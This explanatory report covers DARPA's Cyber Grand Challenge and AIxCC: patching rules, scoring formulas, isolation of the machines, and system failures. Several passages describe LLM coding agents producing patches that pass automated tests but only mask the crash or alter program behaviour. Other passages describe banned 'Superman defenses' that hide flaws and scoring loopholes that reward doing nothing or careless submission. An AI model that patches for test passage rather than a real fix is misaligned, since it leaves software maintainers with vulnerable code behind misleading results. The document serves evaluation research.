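DARPA banned several ways of hiding a crash. Patches could not alter the harness or the functional tests, or use what DARPA called "Superman defenses", unrealistic changes that hide a problem. DARPA's example involved a *double free*, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory. DARPA also banned running the faulty code in a separate process so that the sanitizer no longer detected the failure. In Java, patches could not use a Security Manager, a component that blocks certain operations, to contain the flaw.

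A team that used such tricks risked disqualification. Deciding whether a change is "unrealistic" takes judgement, so DARPA planned further reviews of the patches after the round, possibly including reviews by people.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A machine can check that a patch compiles, passes the tests and stops the known crash. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls a patch "plausible" if it passes these checks, and notes that they cannot fully verify its correctness. Full verification requires someone to know what the program is supposed to do. A plausible patch is *semantically incorrect* if it does not properly fix the flaw or if it changes the program in a way it should not.

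After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested how common such patches are. They gave the 63 known flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been available to the contestants. For each flaw, the agents received a working proof and the crash report, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. The researchers built the patched programs, replayed the proof and ran the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

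The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with 16 to 21% for accurate finalists, a range that matches the share of patches the contest counted as wrong for Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. The comparison is not exact, because the contest's count could include patches that failed an automatic check, while the laboratory figures cover only patches that had passed. The laboratory checks were also less demanding because they did not use every team's proofs. Some of the rejected patches might therefore have failed in the contest without human review.

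None of Shellphish's patches were counted as wrong, but only 11 were counted in total. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which may have helped. Most of the patches from Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain were wrong, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

One common failure is to treat the symptom. Some of the PDFBox flaws were endless loops, and the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The program then stops in time to pass the test, but the mistake that prevented the loop from finishing remains, and the limit might cut off a large but legitimate file. In other cases an agent enlarged a block of memory when the real error was an off-by-one size calculation. In the mail server, this would be like giving the sender's name 256 bytes instead of 64, which would prevent the crash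 from the 200-byte name but not from a 300-byte one.

The other common failure is a patch that removes the flaw but also changes what the program does. A patch for the image library libavif stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that those colours depend on. In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, an attacker could use symbolic links (files that point to other files) to reach outside the permitted folder. The patch should only have checked where each link led, but it instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so an archive would no longer unpack as its creator intended. The functional tests did not cover either change.

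Team Atlanta repeated the experiment in February 2026 with ten combinations of coding agents and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. About 20% of the best combination's passing patches and about 40% of the weakest's were still semantically incorrect. The reviewers found 145 such patches. The most common problem was unwanted changes in behaviour, which affected 55 patches, while 38 treated only the symptom. The reviewers disagreed about four patches, so even human review does not always give a definite answer. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them are unreliable.

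Team Atlanta also tried having another agent choose the best of several passing patches for the same flaw. The chosen patches were usually better than those of any single agent, and three candidates gave most of the benefit. Comparing patches seems to help because one that repairs the real cause often looks simpler than one that adds checks around it.

The same problem affects published measurements of patching ability. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations that only replay the original proof overstate the share of solved flaws by a factor of 1.83 on average.

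### The 1Password study of newer models

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, found much worse results on harder flaws. The researchers chose six serious flaws in widely used software such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The maintainers had disclosed them between March and May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the repairs in training. Every official repair involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

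The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model had 540 attempts at each flaw, across three working environments and nine prompts. Some prompts gave correct information about the cause, and others gave deliberately wrong information, as a mistaken colleague might. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked for the official repair.

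1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without unwanted effects. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour in some other way. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one or did both. These figures cannot be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues, because they counted only patches that had already passed automatic tests.

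Some patches that counted as fixes were fragile. In one flaw, the Java toolkit Spring AI passed user input to a component that could run it as code. A sound repair replaces that component with a restricted one. Both models often kept the original component and neutralised certain characters in the input instead. This could stop the known attack, but an attacker might find another input that gets through.

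The study's grading had serious weaknesses. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and the researchers averaged the grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, notes that the paper itself admits these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post also says the graders treated the first official repair of the Linux flaw as correct, although it contained an off-by-one error. According to the post, 248 of the models' patches repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in only 24.

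Other choices made the models look worse. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) summarises a Trail of Bits review, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, not the highest available. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the tools. It reports a success rate of 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The flyingpenguin post gives the rate with correct guidance as 65.0%, which it attributes to the original paper. 1Password updated the paper in October, which may explain the difference, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

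Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. Trail of Bits was not a neutral reviewer, because it was a partner in an OpenAI project and the 1Password paper criticised two of that project's patches. Hussain (2026) mentions this connection in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, which also criticises the 1Password paper for arithmetic errors and missing citations. The 86% is compatible with 1Password's much lower figure because a patch can block the attack used to test it and still leave another way in, as the Spring AI patches did.

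## Turning proofs and patches into a score

After the referee judges the proofs and patches, the organisers combine the results into one score for each team. Teams know the scoring formula in advance, so it influences what they build as well as who wins. If successful attacks earn many points and broken patches lose none, teams will build machines that attack constantly and patch carelessly.

### The aims of the 2016 scorers

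Price and colleagues wanted the CGC formula to be fair, resistant to collusion, relevant to the real world and fully automatic. To be fair, the formula could penalise a result, such as a patched program that used too much memory, but not the method that produced it. Resistance to collusion was meant to keep teams working on security instead of secretly helping one another or looking for weaknesses in the scoring.

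DARPA published draft formulas, took public comments until 14 February 2014 and finalized them on 10 March. The draft formula for the qualifier would have given points to a machine that returned the original program unchanged, but the final version gave it zero. DARPA refused later requests for changes because teams were already building their machines around the rules.

### The 2016 formula

The qualifier and the final used the same basic formula for each challenge set:

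score = availability × security × evaluation

*Availability* measured how well the team's version of the service still worked. *Security* depended on whether attacks against that version succeeded, and the machine earned *evaluation* points for proving flaws. In the qualifier, a team's total was the sum of its scores on all the challenge sets. In the final, the organisers scored every active challenge set in every round and added up the results.

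| Term | Qualifier, 2015 | Final, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1: the lower of the functionality and performance scores | The same, but 0 for one round when a team replaces the service |
| Security | 0 if the patch stops none of the organisers' reference proofs; otherwise 1 + (R + C)/2 | 2 if no rival's proof succeeds that round; 1 if any does |
| Evaluation | 2 if the machine's proof works on the original program; otherwise 1 | 1 + x/6, where x is the number of rivals whose copy the machine breaks |

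R is the share of reference proofs that the patch stops. C is 1 if the patch stops every competitor's proof and 0 otherwise.

The functionality score came from the service polls and the performance score from the increase in resource use. Even a small failure or increase lowered these scores by a disproportionate amount. In the qualifier, a program that used twice as much memory or processor time scored zero. DARPA told teams that it measured increases against a version repaired by a human expert, so that a machine would not lose points for the extra resources a good repair unavoidably uses. Price and colleagues instead describe the original program as the baseline.

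The organisers multiplied the terms to signal that all three mattered. If they had added the terms, a machine could have made up for a broken service with successful attacks. With multiplication, a mail server that never answers scores zero however secure it is. In the qualifier, a perfect patch with a working proof earned 4 points, a perfect patch alone earned 2, and a proof without a patch earned nothing. A proof that broke a rival's otherwise perfect patch reduced the rival's 4 points to 3.

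In the final, the security term never fell below 1, so even an unpatched, vulnerable service earned points. fuzyll (2016) calculated in *the only winning move* that a machine that did nothing could have come third.

The contest software multiplied the final's scores by 100, for a maximum of 400 points per service per round. Suppose a machine's copy of the mail server has an availability of 0.95, no rival breaks it, and the machine's own attack works on three of its six rivals. Evaluation is then 1 + 3/6 = 1.5, and the score is 0.95 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 285.

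If the machine also broke the other three rivals' mail servers, it would gain 95 points. But if a single rival broke the machine's mail server, the machine's score would fall by half, to 142.5. A second successful attacker would gain points without reducing the machine's score further.

### Sock puppets

Anyone eligible could enter the qualifier online, so the organisers worried that one group might register extra teams, known as *sock puppets*, to help its main one. DARPA listed several such schemes and one that a team could carry out alone.

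| Scheme | How it would earn points | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof stuffing | A team submits thousands of proofs of one flaw so that they look like many discoveries | Only one proof per challenge set counts |
| Crash dummies | Puppets submit programs with secret flaws that only the main team knows how to trigger | Evaluation counts only proofs against the original program |
| Reference collusion | Puppets submit proofs only of flaws that the main team has patched | Competitors' proofs never join the reference set |
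| Consensus collusion | Puppets put a secret marker in their proofs, and the main team's patch blocks anything containing it | A patch earns nothing extra for the number of competitors' proofs it stops |

In the mail server example, the puppets could put the same unusual word in every 200-byte name. The main team's patch would reject messages containing that word without adding the missing length check. If the security score rose with the number of proofs stopped, the puppets could raise the main team's score by submitting more proofs.

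These protections made the scoring less fair in some cases. In the first practice event, some programs contained flaws that the organisers had no reference proof for. A machine that repaired only such a flaw could score zero, because its patch stopped none of the reference proofs. A competitor asked DARPA to add the machines' own proofs to the reference set, but DARPA refused because that would have allowed reference collusion. It improved its procedures instead, and in the second practice event every flaw that counted towards the ranking had a reference proof.

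### When patching paid off in the final

Consensus evaluation took a replaced service offline for one round, and the service scored zero for that round. Suppose a rival breaks the machine's mail server every round, while the machine makes no successful attacks of its own. The table compares the machine's total points if it leaves the server alone and if it installs a perfect patch.

| Total after | Attacked service, left alone | Attacked service, replaced | Unattacked service, left alone | Unattacked service, replaced |
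|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 rounds | 300 | 400 | 600 | 400 |

The attacked service recovers the points lost to patching after two rounds and then gains 100 points per round, while a service that nobody attacks never recovers them. Successful attacks on rivals do not change the break-even point, because evaluation multiplies both totals equally. The break-even point does depend on the quality of the patch, since recovery takes three rounds at an availability of 0.75 and never happens at 0.5.

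A machine could also patch a service before any rival had broken it, but it would lose 200 points by doing so. If the machine instead waits for a successful attack, submits its patch in the next round and loses the round after that, it gives up 100 points in the first round, 100 in the second and 200 in the third, for a total of 400. Patching in advance is therefore better only if the chance of a successful attack is above one half. A machine that reacts within the same round as the attack loses only 300 points, which raises the threshold to two thirds.

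Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 challenge sets, so waiting to patch was usually the better choice. Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only after an attack would have produced higher scores. This information was not available to the machines at the start. They also had no schedule for when each service would leave the contest, although DARPA planned to keep each one for at least ten rounds. A patch fielded late might not have time to make up for the points lost by fielding it.

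### How the machines responded to the rules

Many machines patched too early. One team replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them, and another replaced about half. A third team usually waited for a successful attack, but then kept its patch even when the availability score was zero, because its developers had removed the code that responded to poor availability at the last minute. In a single round, five of the seven teams made a total of ten replacements, according to an archive page from Lunge Technology, which curates the contest's records.

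The penalty discouraged repeated replacement, as the organisers intended. In interviews after the event, teams said it had led them to delay patches or avoid replacing a service twice.

Failed attacks carried no penalty, so some machines kept sending generic proofs when they had no working ones. These had a small chance of succeeding by luck, gave the defenders more traffic to analyse, and could hide a real attack. But one machine appears to have mishandled its generic proofs. At least twice it replaced a working proof with a generic one, which then failed in later rounds.

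One team left infinite loops running in rivals' services, which also suited the scoring formula because the loops could lower a rival's availability score. DARPA had limited the number of proofs per round to stop teams from overwhelming one another with traffic, but a loop needed only one successful attack. A 15-second limit on each run of a program restricted the damage from a single loop.

The organisers expected teams to move heavy computation into the network filters, but most teams avoided filters altogether. Some said afterwards that they could not predict the slowdown and feared a large penalty. Changing a filter also caused a round of downtime, just like replacing a program.

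Secrecy made such predictions harder. The organisers did not explain exactly what they measured, partly to prevent teams from gaming the measurements, and instead let teams test their programs on a practice system. Price and colleagues concede that the secrecy led some teams to misunderstand how performance affected their scores.

### From the 2023 draft to the 2025 formula

DARPA cited the CGC scorers' article in its 2023 draft rules for the AIxCC semifinal and adopted similar aims. The draft formula still relied heavily on multiplication. It included a *diversity multiplier*, which rewarded systems for handling many types of flaw. It also gave diminishing returns for finding flaws without patching them. In DARPA's example, with a maximum of 50 points, a system that found every flaw but patched none could earn at most 16.6, less than a system that found and patched a quarter of them.

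For the 2025 final, DARPA removed the diversity multiplier and the diminishing returns, and gave each kind of submission a fixed maximum value. The score for one challenge was:

challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)

VDS (vulnerability discovery score) is the total for proofs, and PRS (program repair score) is the total for patches. SAS covers the system's verdicts on SARIF reports, BDL covers bundles, and AM is the accuracy multiplier. A team's final score was the sum of its challenge scores.

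A proof was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on a SARIF report up to 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, the values reflect how much work a submission saves a developer, since a patch offers a solution while a proof only shows that there is a problem.

The values also fell over time. DARPA multiplied each of them by

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time allowed)

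An immediate submission therefore earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. For a verdict on a SARIF report, time was measured from when the report arrived.

A correct bundle containing a proof and a patch earned a bonus of half their combined value. Adding a SARIF report to that bundle earned 3 more points. A report bundled with only a patch earned 2 points, and one bundled with only a proof earned 1. Since a proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, the maximum for a bundle was 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points.

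If any pairing was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's guide sets the extra points for the SARIF report to zero when a pairing is wrong, which would limit the loss to 4 points. A bundle lost value over time only through the proof and patch inside it, and systems could revise it until the deadline.

The accuracy multiplier was AM = 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of counted submissions that were right. DARPA calculated it separately for each challenge, so mistakes on one project did not reduce the points earned on another. Even so, Theori would have finished second without the penalties.

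### A worked example from 2025

Suppose a system proves the flaw in the mail server a quarter of the way through the time allowed. The time multiplier is 0.5 + 0.75/2 = 0.875, so the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. The system submits a correct patch at the halfway point, when the multiplier is 0.75, and earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Correctly bundling the two adds 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125 points. The total is 9.375 points from three accurate submissions.

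| Wrong submissions besides the three right ones | Share right (r) | Accuracy multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.38 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.938 | 8.79 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.684 | 6.41 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 3.22 |

A system's first few mistakes barely lower its score. If it has made none, one wrong patch takes off about 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw adds at least 3, even at the last minute. Submitting a patch is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. After nine mistakes, another one takes off about 0.32 points, and the patch needs roughly a 9% chance. DARPA designed the multiplier to discourage brute-force guessing, and it does make thousands of random submissions pointless, but it still rewards systems for submitting patches that will probably fail.

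A patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests had no effect on accuracy, because programmers routinely revise a change after a failed test. Working duplicate proofs had no effect either. Duplicate patches did count as mistakes, as did proofs that failed to reproduce a crash and verdicts that the system later changed.

### How the 2025 teams adapted

All seven systems submitted proofs as soon as they had them. They still tried to remove duplicates, because only the last proof of each flaw earned points, and resubmitting one could reduce its value by up to half.

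Teams were more cautious with patches. Shellphish waited at least an hour to find a smaller set of patches that covered more of its proofs. Theori waited at least 45 minutes to submit patches without a proof, and did so only if its earlier patches had succeeded often enough. The system from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain waited until half the time had passed, which reduced the maximum value of a patch from 6 points to 4.5. Lacrosse planned to wait until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch would be worth little more than 3 points.

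The teams also handled SARIF reports differently. The organisers sent out 13, of which eight were valid. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits called a report correct only if it matched one of their own proofs, and otherwise gave no verdict. This protected their accuracy but gave up points for recognising the five invalid reports. Theori initially called unmatched reports incorrect and changed its verdict if it later found evidence for them, though each change counted as one mistake.

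A patch did not earn more points for fixing more flaws. According to DARPA's guide, one patch that repaired all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev could earn at most 6 points, while five separate patches could earn 30. DARPA wanted to reward specific patches, but a maintainer might well prefer to review one change that fixes the whole function.

### What each formula rewards

The 2016 final scored machines on how well their proofs and patches worked against rivals. A proof earned points only if it worked on a rival's current program, so even an excellent proof earned nothing once every rival had patched the flaw. A patch increased the security term only if it stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The same machine could therefore earn very different scores against different opponents, so its total is not an independent measure of its ability.

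The 2025 formula rewarded usefulness to maintainers. A proof of a given flaw had the same maximum value whether one team found it or all seven did. Because the formula added the terms, a system that was good at patching but poor at finding flaws could still do well. The fixed values reflect DARPA's priorities. A system that immediately proved ten flaws and patched none would earn at most 20 points, while one that immediately patched four and proved none could earn 24. That weighting suits a maintainer who wants repairs, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the systems can attack. The formula also gave no credit for turning a crash into a break-in or for adapting to an opponent.

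The two finals also had different penalties for guessing. In 2016, teams lost no points for random attacks, but they lost a round of points for patching a service, even if the patch was perfect. In 2025, wrong proofs and wrong patches both reduced a team's accuracy, and a good patch had no such penalty.

DARPA also relied less on automation in 2025. The CGC scorers tried to design a formula that would still work if teams broke the rules. The AIxCC guide states that its formula might contain loopholes and prohibits exploiting them. *PatchIsland* reports that the organisers checked the submitted patches manually after the competition.

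*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) argues that reducing security to one number can encourage bad security practices, citing the high score of a machine that does nothing. To test its own scoring method, the paper simulates various strategies and checks whether an unrealistic one can win. Price and colleagues had made a similar check by considering teams that only attacked, only defended or did nothing, and they knew that an inactive machine would still earn points in the final. But how well it did depended on how many services the other machines broke, which the organisers could not know in advance. If the machines had broken most of the services, doing nothing would have earned far less and early patching would often have been the right choice.

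## Running the contest without human help

A score means little unless the machines compete without human help and the referee measures them consistently. In 2016 DARPA put all seven machines on one stage and cut them off from outside networks. In 2025 each team built its system in a commercial cloud, and DARPA locked the team out of it when the round began.

### The machines on stage in 2016

DARPA supplied the same hardware to every finalist, so no team could win by buying faster computers. According to Advanced HPC, which provided the equipment, each rack weighed about a ton and held 64 computers, each with two processors and 256 GB of memory. The installation needed liquid cooling and 250 kilowatts of power, more than the hotel could supply.

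The teams worked on their machines over a remote connection, which DARPA planned to cut at 3 pm on 3 August, the day before the final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) warned that moving the computers onto the stage might end access as early as 28 July, so by then every machine had to start up ready to compete. After the cut-off, the organisers removed the cables and certified the *air gap*, the machines' physical separation from all outside networks. They might then run several competitions, without signalling to the machines when the real one began.

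The organisers wanted spectators to see this isolation. They raised the stage off the floor to rule out hidden network cables and asked the electricians to leave all the wiring in view. An electrician quoted in DARPA's *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT* said the crew normally hides its cables and found the result ugly. Only the referees and the programme manager could cross the air gap, and they could not take phones with them.

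To get the results to the audience, a robot picked up optical discs inside the gap and dropped them outside. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, identifies them as Blu-ray discs and describes the robot as the only data link to the outside. The discs travelled only outward, so nobody could use them to send instructions to a machine.

The game began at 9 am in front of 5,000 empty seats. By noon it had reached round 29, an average of about six minutes per round. The main show, with commentators and animations, started at 5 pm. DARPA sped up its presentation of the earlier rounds so that the show would catch up with the game and the audience could see the end live.

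Team members could watch all day but could not touch anything, even to restart a program that had stopped. A hardware failure would not automatically stop the game; the programme manager would decide whether to stop it. Teams could leave sealed installation discs with the referees, who might try to rebuild a machine after a catastrophic failure without the team's help.

### The referee's work in each round

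The competing machines never connected to one another. *CGC Monitor* (Thompson and Vidas, 2018), a paper by two of the organisers, describes a game in which the referee carried out every move. Each team had its own group of referee computers. One ran the team's services, another sent them legitimate requests, and a third launched the rivals' attacks. All of this traffic passed through a network filter that the team could program. Each competing machine had one cable for exchanging files with the referee and another that gave it a copy of its own incoming traffic.

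At the start of a round, the referee could add new services and retire old ones. Each machine could then download the active services and its rivals' latest patches and filters, and upload its own patches, filters and proofs.

The referee mixed the rivals' attacks in with thousands of legitimate requests to the services, according to DARPA's programme for the event, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*. A defending machine therefore had to work out for itself which messages were attacks. At the end of the round, the referee calculated the scores and told each machine how well its services had worked and which of its proofs had succeeded. The feedback reported timeouts, failed connections and wrong answers separately, which could help a machine tell a slow patch from a broken one.

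The teams did not know how many programs to expect. Brumley (2018), who led the company behind Mayhem, recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that there could have been 10, 100 or 1,000. He explains that Mayhem had to shift computing power between programs by itself.

A team might also have tried to hack the contest infrastructure. To detect this, the organisers reproduced all of it in a simulator running on 32 servers. They ran the teams' patches, filters and proofs there and watched for signs of tampering with the operating system, such as a program changing its own permissions. Thompson and Vidas report finding no such attempt.

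### Rehearsals in 2016

Before the final, each machine connected to the real infrastructure and played at least four rounds against a fake opponent. The game could begin at any point in the session. DARPA's *Event FAQ* (2016) reminded teams that they had received the programs beforehand and could prepare patches and attacks by hand. These trials therefore tested whether a machine could follow the contest's procedures, but gave little evidence of whether it could find flaws.

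The trials also exposed mistakes by the organisers. Until mid-March 2016, the infrastructure sometimes accepted badly formed filter files. Until 25 March, it also applied an upper limit to the performance values it reported instead of a lower limit. In a live final, a machine might have withdrawn a good patch in response to an incorrect value.

Teams could also try out patches on the practice system, which the organisers called the "sparring partner".

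### Making the 2016 scores repeatable

The organisers wanted the referee to give the same scores every time it replayed a round with the same submissions, so they generated all the random numbers available to services and proofs from a *seed*, a starting value that determines the whole sequence.

Anyone who knew the seed in advance could predict the secret bytes in the flag page and submit them without exploiting a flaw. DARPA itself also did not want to be able to predict the outcome. To prevent both, the organisers made the seed from contributions by DARPA and all the teams, so that no single party controlled it. They also committed to an order for releasing the challenge sets and chose the operating system's kernel months ahead. Choosing the kernel early made it harder for someone to insert a weakness after the contest was public, but also made security updates harder to apply.

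Time was harder to control. The organisers assessed network filters by elapsed time, which also includes delays the filter didn't cause. Suppose a session with the mail server normally takes 10 milliseconds. If the operating system pauses it for one millisecond to do something else, the session takes 10% longer, and the rules allowed only a 5% increase without penalty.

The organisers also tried counting the filtering computer's processor cycles, but the counts varied too much on Linux. Price and colleagues obtained repeatable elapsed times only after moving all the infrastructure to FreeBSD, another Unix-like operating system, and carefully tuning its kernel. They advise future organisers to avoid elapsed time altogether. When they could not make a measurement consistent enough, they adjusted the scoring formula to limit its effect.

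The teams had developed their machines on a 32-bit Linux version of DECREE, but the final used a version built on a different system, running on 64-bit computers. The organisers had to make both versions look identical to the programs running on them.

### The 2025 rounds

Teams had to take part in three unscored rehearsals before the AIxCC final. DARPA called them exhibition rounds and scheduled them to open on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025. The rounds used different challenges from the final but imitated its conditions, so that the teams and the organisers could fix problems beforehand. The scored round began only three weeks after the start of the last rehearsal.

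In the semifinal, the systems ran in a restricted environment that the organisers controlled. For the final, each team set up its own installation on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. DARPA gave each team $100,000 of Azure credit for development and a separate account for each round. Each team had to be able to build its entire system with a single command and show through an automatic health check that the system was ready. DARPA revoked the team's access when the round opened. This arrangement gave teams more freedom but also made them responsible for keeping a large cloud installation running for six days.

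The scored round had seven phases, averaging about 20 hours each. The organisers spread the challenges across phases to limit how many a system had to handle at once, and released all the challenges in a phase together. Zhang and colleagues report no deliberate pattern in how the organisers assigned challenges to phases.

Each system had to control its own spending, because if a team exceeded its budget of $85,000 for Azure or $50,000 for commercial language models, any later submission would earn nothing. No team used up either budget. The companies that ran the language models also restricted how fast a customer could send requests.

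The systems could not be completely air-gapped because the commercial models ran on their owners' computers. DARPA let the systems connect only to the competition's own servers, the approved models and whatever they needed to build and run the challenge projects. Teams could not use other outside computing power or private online services without approval.

This dependence on outside companies caused failures that the 2016 machines could not have had. During the exhibition rounds, Team Atlanta hit request limits, used up daily quotas and faced unexplained outages. In response, it added ways to handle each problem and sent all requests through software that could work with several model providers.

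### Mayhem's failure in 2016

Mayhem led for most of the 2016 final but broke down in the second half. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that the system crashed more than halfway through, which would be after about round 48. TechBeacon, a technology news site, says it was inactive for most of the last part of the event and then suddenly recovered. Mayhem still had the highest score, which DARPA confirmed after an audit.

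Mayhem could win despite breaking down partly because its services ran on the referee's computers, where they could continue to answer requests and earn points after Mayhem itself had stopped. It would have lost the chance to patch new services and prepare new attacks, but inactive machines still received generous scores under the contest's formula.

The cause of the failure is not established. Communications of the ACM calls it an "availability crisis", which might mean that the services were working badly. That differs from a machine that stops submitting, although one could have led to the other. Brumley's article about the contest does not mention the failure.

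### System failures in 2025

Every finalist except all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain had a known system failure in the scored round. The table separates the causes that teams identified from those that Zhang and colleagues inferred.

| Team | What happened | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Its score levelled off after phase 3 | Wireshark probably filled its disks | Inferred from the timing |
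| Theori | Its score levelled off after phase 4 | Probably Wireshark, perhaps made worse by unfinished work from phase 1 | Inferred from the timing and partial telemetry |
| Lacrosse | It did almost nothing after the early phases | Its main scheduling computer ran out of memory | The team's own investigation |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | It lost most of its patch points | A bug in the code that submitted patches | The team's own investigation |
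| Shellphish | Several parts of its system malfunctioned | Mistakes including a wrong language-model budget setting | The team's own investigation |
| Team Atlanta | It did no visible work on the POI challenges | Unknown | The team identified the failure but not its cause |

The Wireshark explanation is plausible. One Wireshark challenge in phase 3 had 47 harnesses that each took up about 20.9 GB once compiled, or about 1 TB in total, which could crash a system that did not manage its disks carefully. But Theori continued to score in phase 4, so Wireshark cannot have stopped its system immediately. Theori's telemetry also showed language-model activity on a phase 1 challenge during phase 3, which suggests that the system was not clearing old work. That would have left less room for new challenges.

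Stopping early was especially damaging because many of the easier flaws came later. In a laboratory test after the contest, ordinary fuzzing found most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, all of which appeared in phase 3 or later. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the differences in score.

Lacrosse's failure shows the danger of relying on one central computer. Team Atlanta had tried to avoid this by building three systems for finding flaws that shared as little as possible, so that if one failed, the others could continue. One was a cautious design that worked with both C and Java, and the other two each specialised in one of those languages.

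This protection did not help with POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files. POI appeared in two challenges that contained seven of the 63 known flaws. The only telemetry from Team Atlanta's system on these challenges was a *heartbeat*, a regular signal that a program is still running. Anyone who checked only the heartbeat would have thought the system was working.

Team Atlanta also came close to a much larger failure. Its system was supposed to leave harnesses unpatched, and it recognised them by looking for "fuzz" in the file path. A few hours before the deadline, a final test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in project names, so the system would have mistaken all the code in those projects for harnesses and left it unpatched. The team fixed the mistake in time, and later found that none of the scored projects had "ossfuzz" in their names.

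Some failures came from reasonable decisions. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw so that its system could keep up with dozens of challenges. For one Wireshark flaw, building the program took most of that time, and the flaw went unpatched. One of the team's patching agents repaired the same flaw in the laboratory, so the failure was probably due more to the time limit than to the agent's ability.

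### What the telemetry could not show

DARPA required every system to send telemetry in a standard format called OpenTelemetry. The data had to cover language-model use, including the requests, the replies and how long they took, and DARPA used it to calculate each team's model spending. More detailed logs were optional. DARPA encouraged teams to send them by giving them the telemetry first and restoring access to their Azure accounts up to a week after the round.

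The organisers had designed the telemetry mainly for live monitoring and scoring, and the teams sent only selected data, so the telemetry often cannot show why a system missed a flaw. The system may have analysed the code and failed to notice the flaw, or it may never have started because a disk was full. Both failures look the same in the results, so a low score is weak evidence that a system lacked ability.

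The 2016 contest produced a better record of the game itself. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the files for each round contain the scores and every filter, patch and proof in use. Researchers can use these files and the seeded random numbers to replay a round and check the result. The files do not explain a machine's decisions, but the evidence for those was on the machines, and teams could copy it after the final.

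Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers record each system's intermediate results, its decisions and the state of the computers it runs on. They also suggest that organisers build a simple system of their own and run it alongside the competitors' systems. If it also failed on Wireshark, for example, the project's size would be a more likely explanation than one team's mistake.

The failures of 2025 suggest specific records to keep. Regular measurements of free disk space and memory would have tested the Wireshark explanation. A log of completed tasks for each challenge would have exposed the POI failure by staying empty while the heartbeat continued. Organisers should also require systems to log every patch they try to submit, so that a bug in the submission code does not look like an inability to write patches. The safest approach would be to make these records compulsory and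 store them outside the competing system, so that they survive a crash.

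## How the 2016 machines worked and how they performed

Seven teams built their machines separately but used much the same steps. Each machine looked for an input that crashed a service, turned the crash into a proof of vulnerability, rewrote the compiled program to block such proofs, and decided whether to deploy the new version.

### Finding a crash

Suppose the imaginary mail server has an undocumented command for restoring old messages, and the missing length check is in the code behind it:

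```
code = first four bytes of the message, read as a number
if code * 3 + 7 == 1000000000:
    copy the sender's name into a 64-byte space
else:
    reply "unknown command"
```

A machine usually started with fuzzing. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), every finalist used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer that records which parts of a program each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and alters it to produce more inputs. This works well if partly correct inputs reach new code. The check above allows no such partial progress, because only one of about 4.3 billion four-byte numbers passes and every wrong number gets the same response, however close it is.

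Xandra could perform 1.8 million fuzzing operations per second, according to GrammaTech. If each operation tried one random number and the whole machine worked on this one check, Xandra would need about 40 minutes on average to get past it, or nearly seven rounds of the contest. With an eight-byte number, it would need more than 300,000 years.

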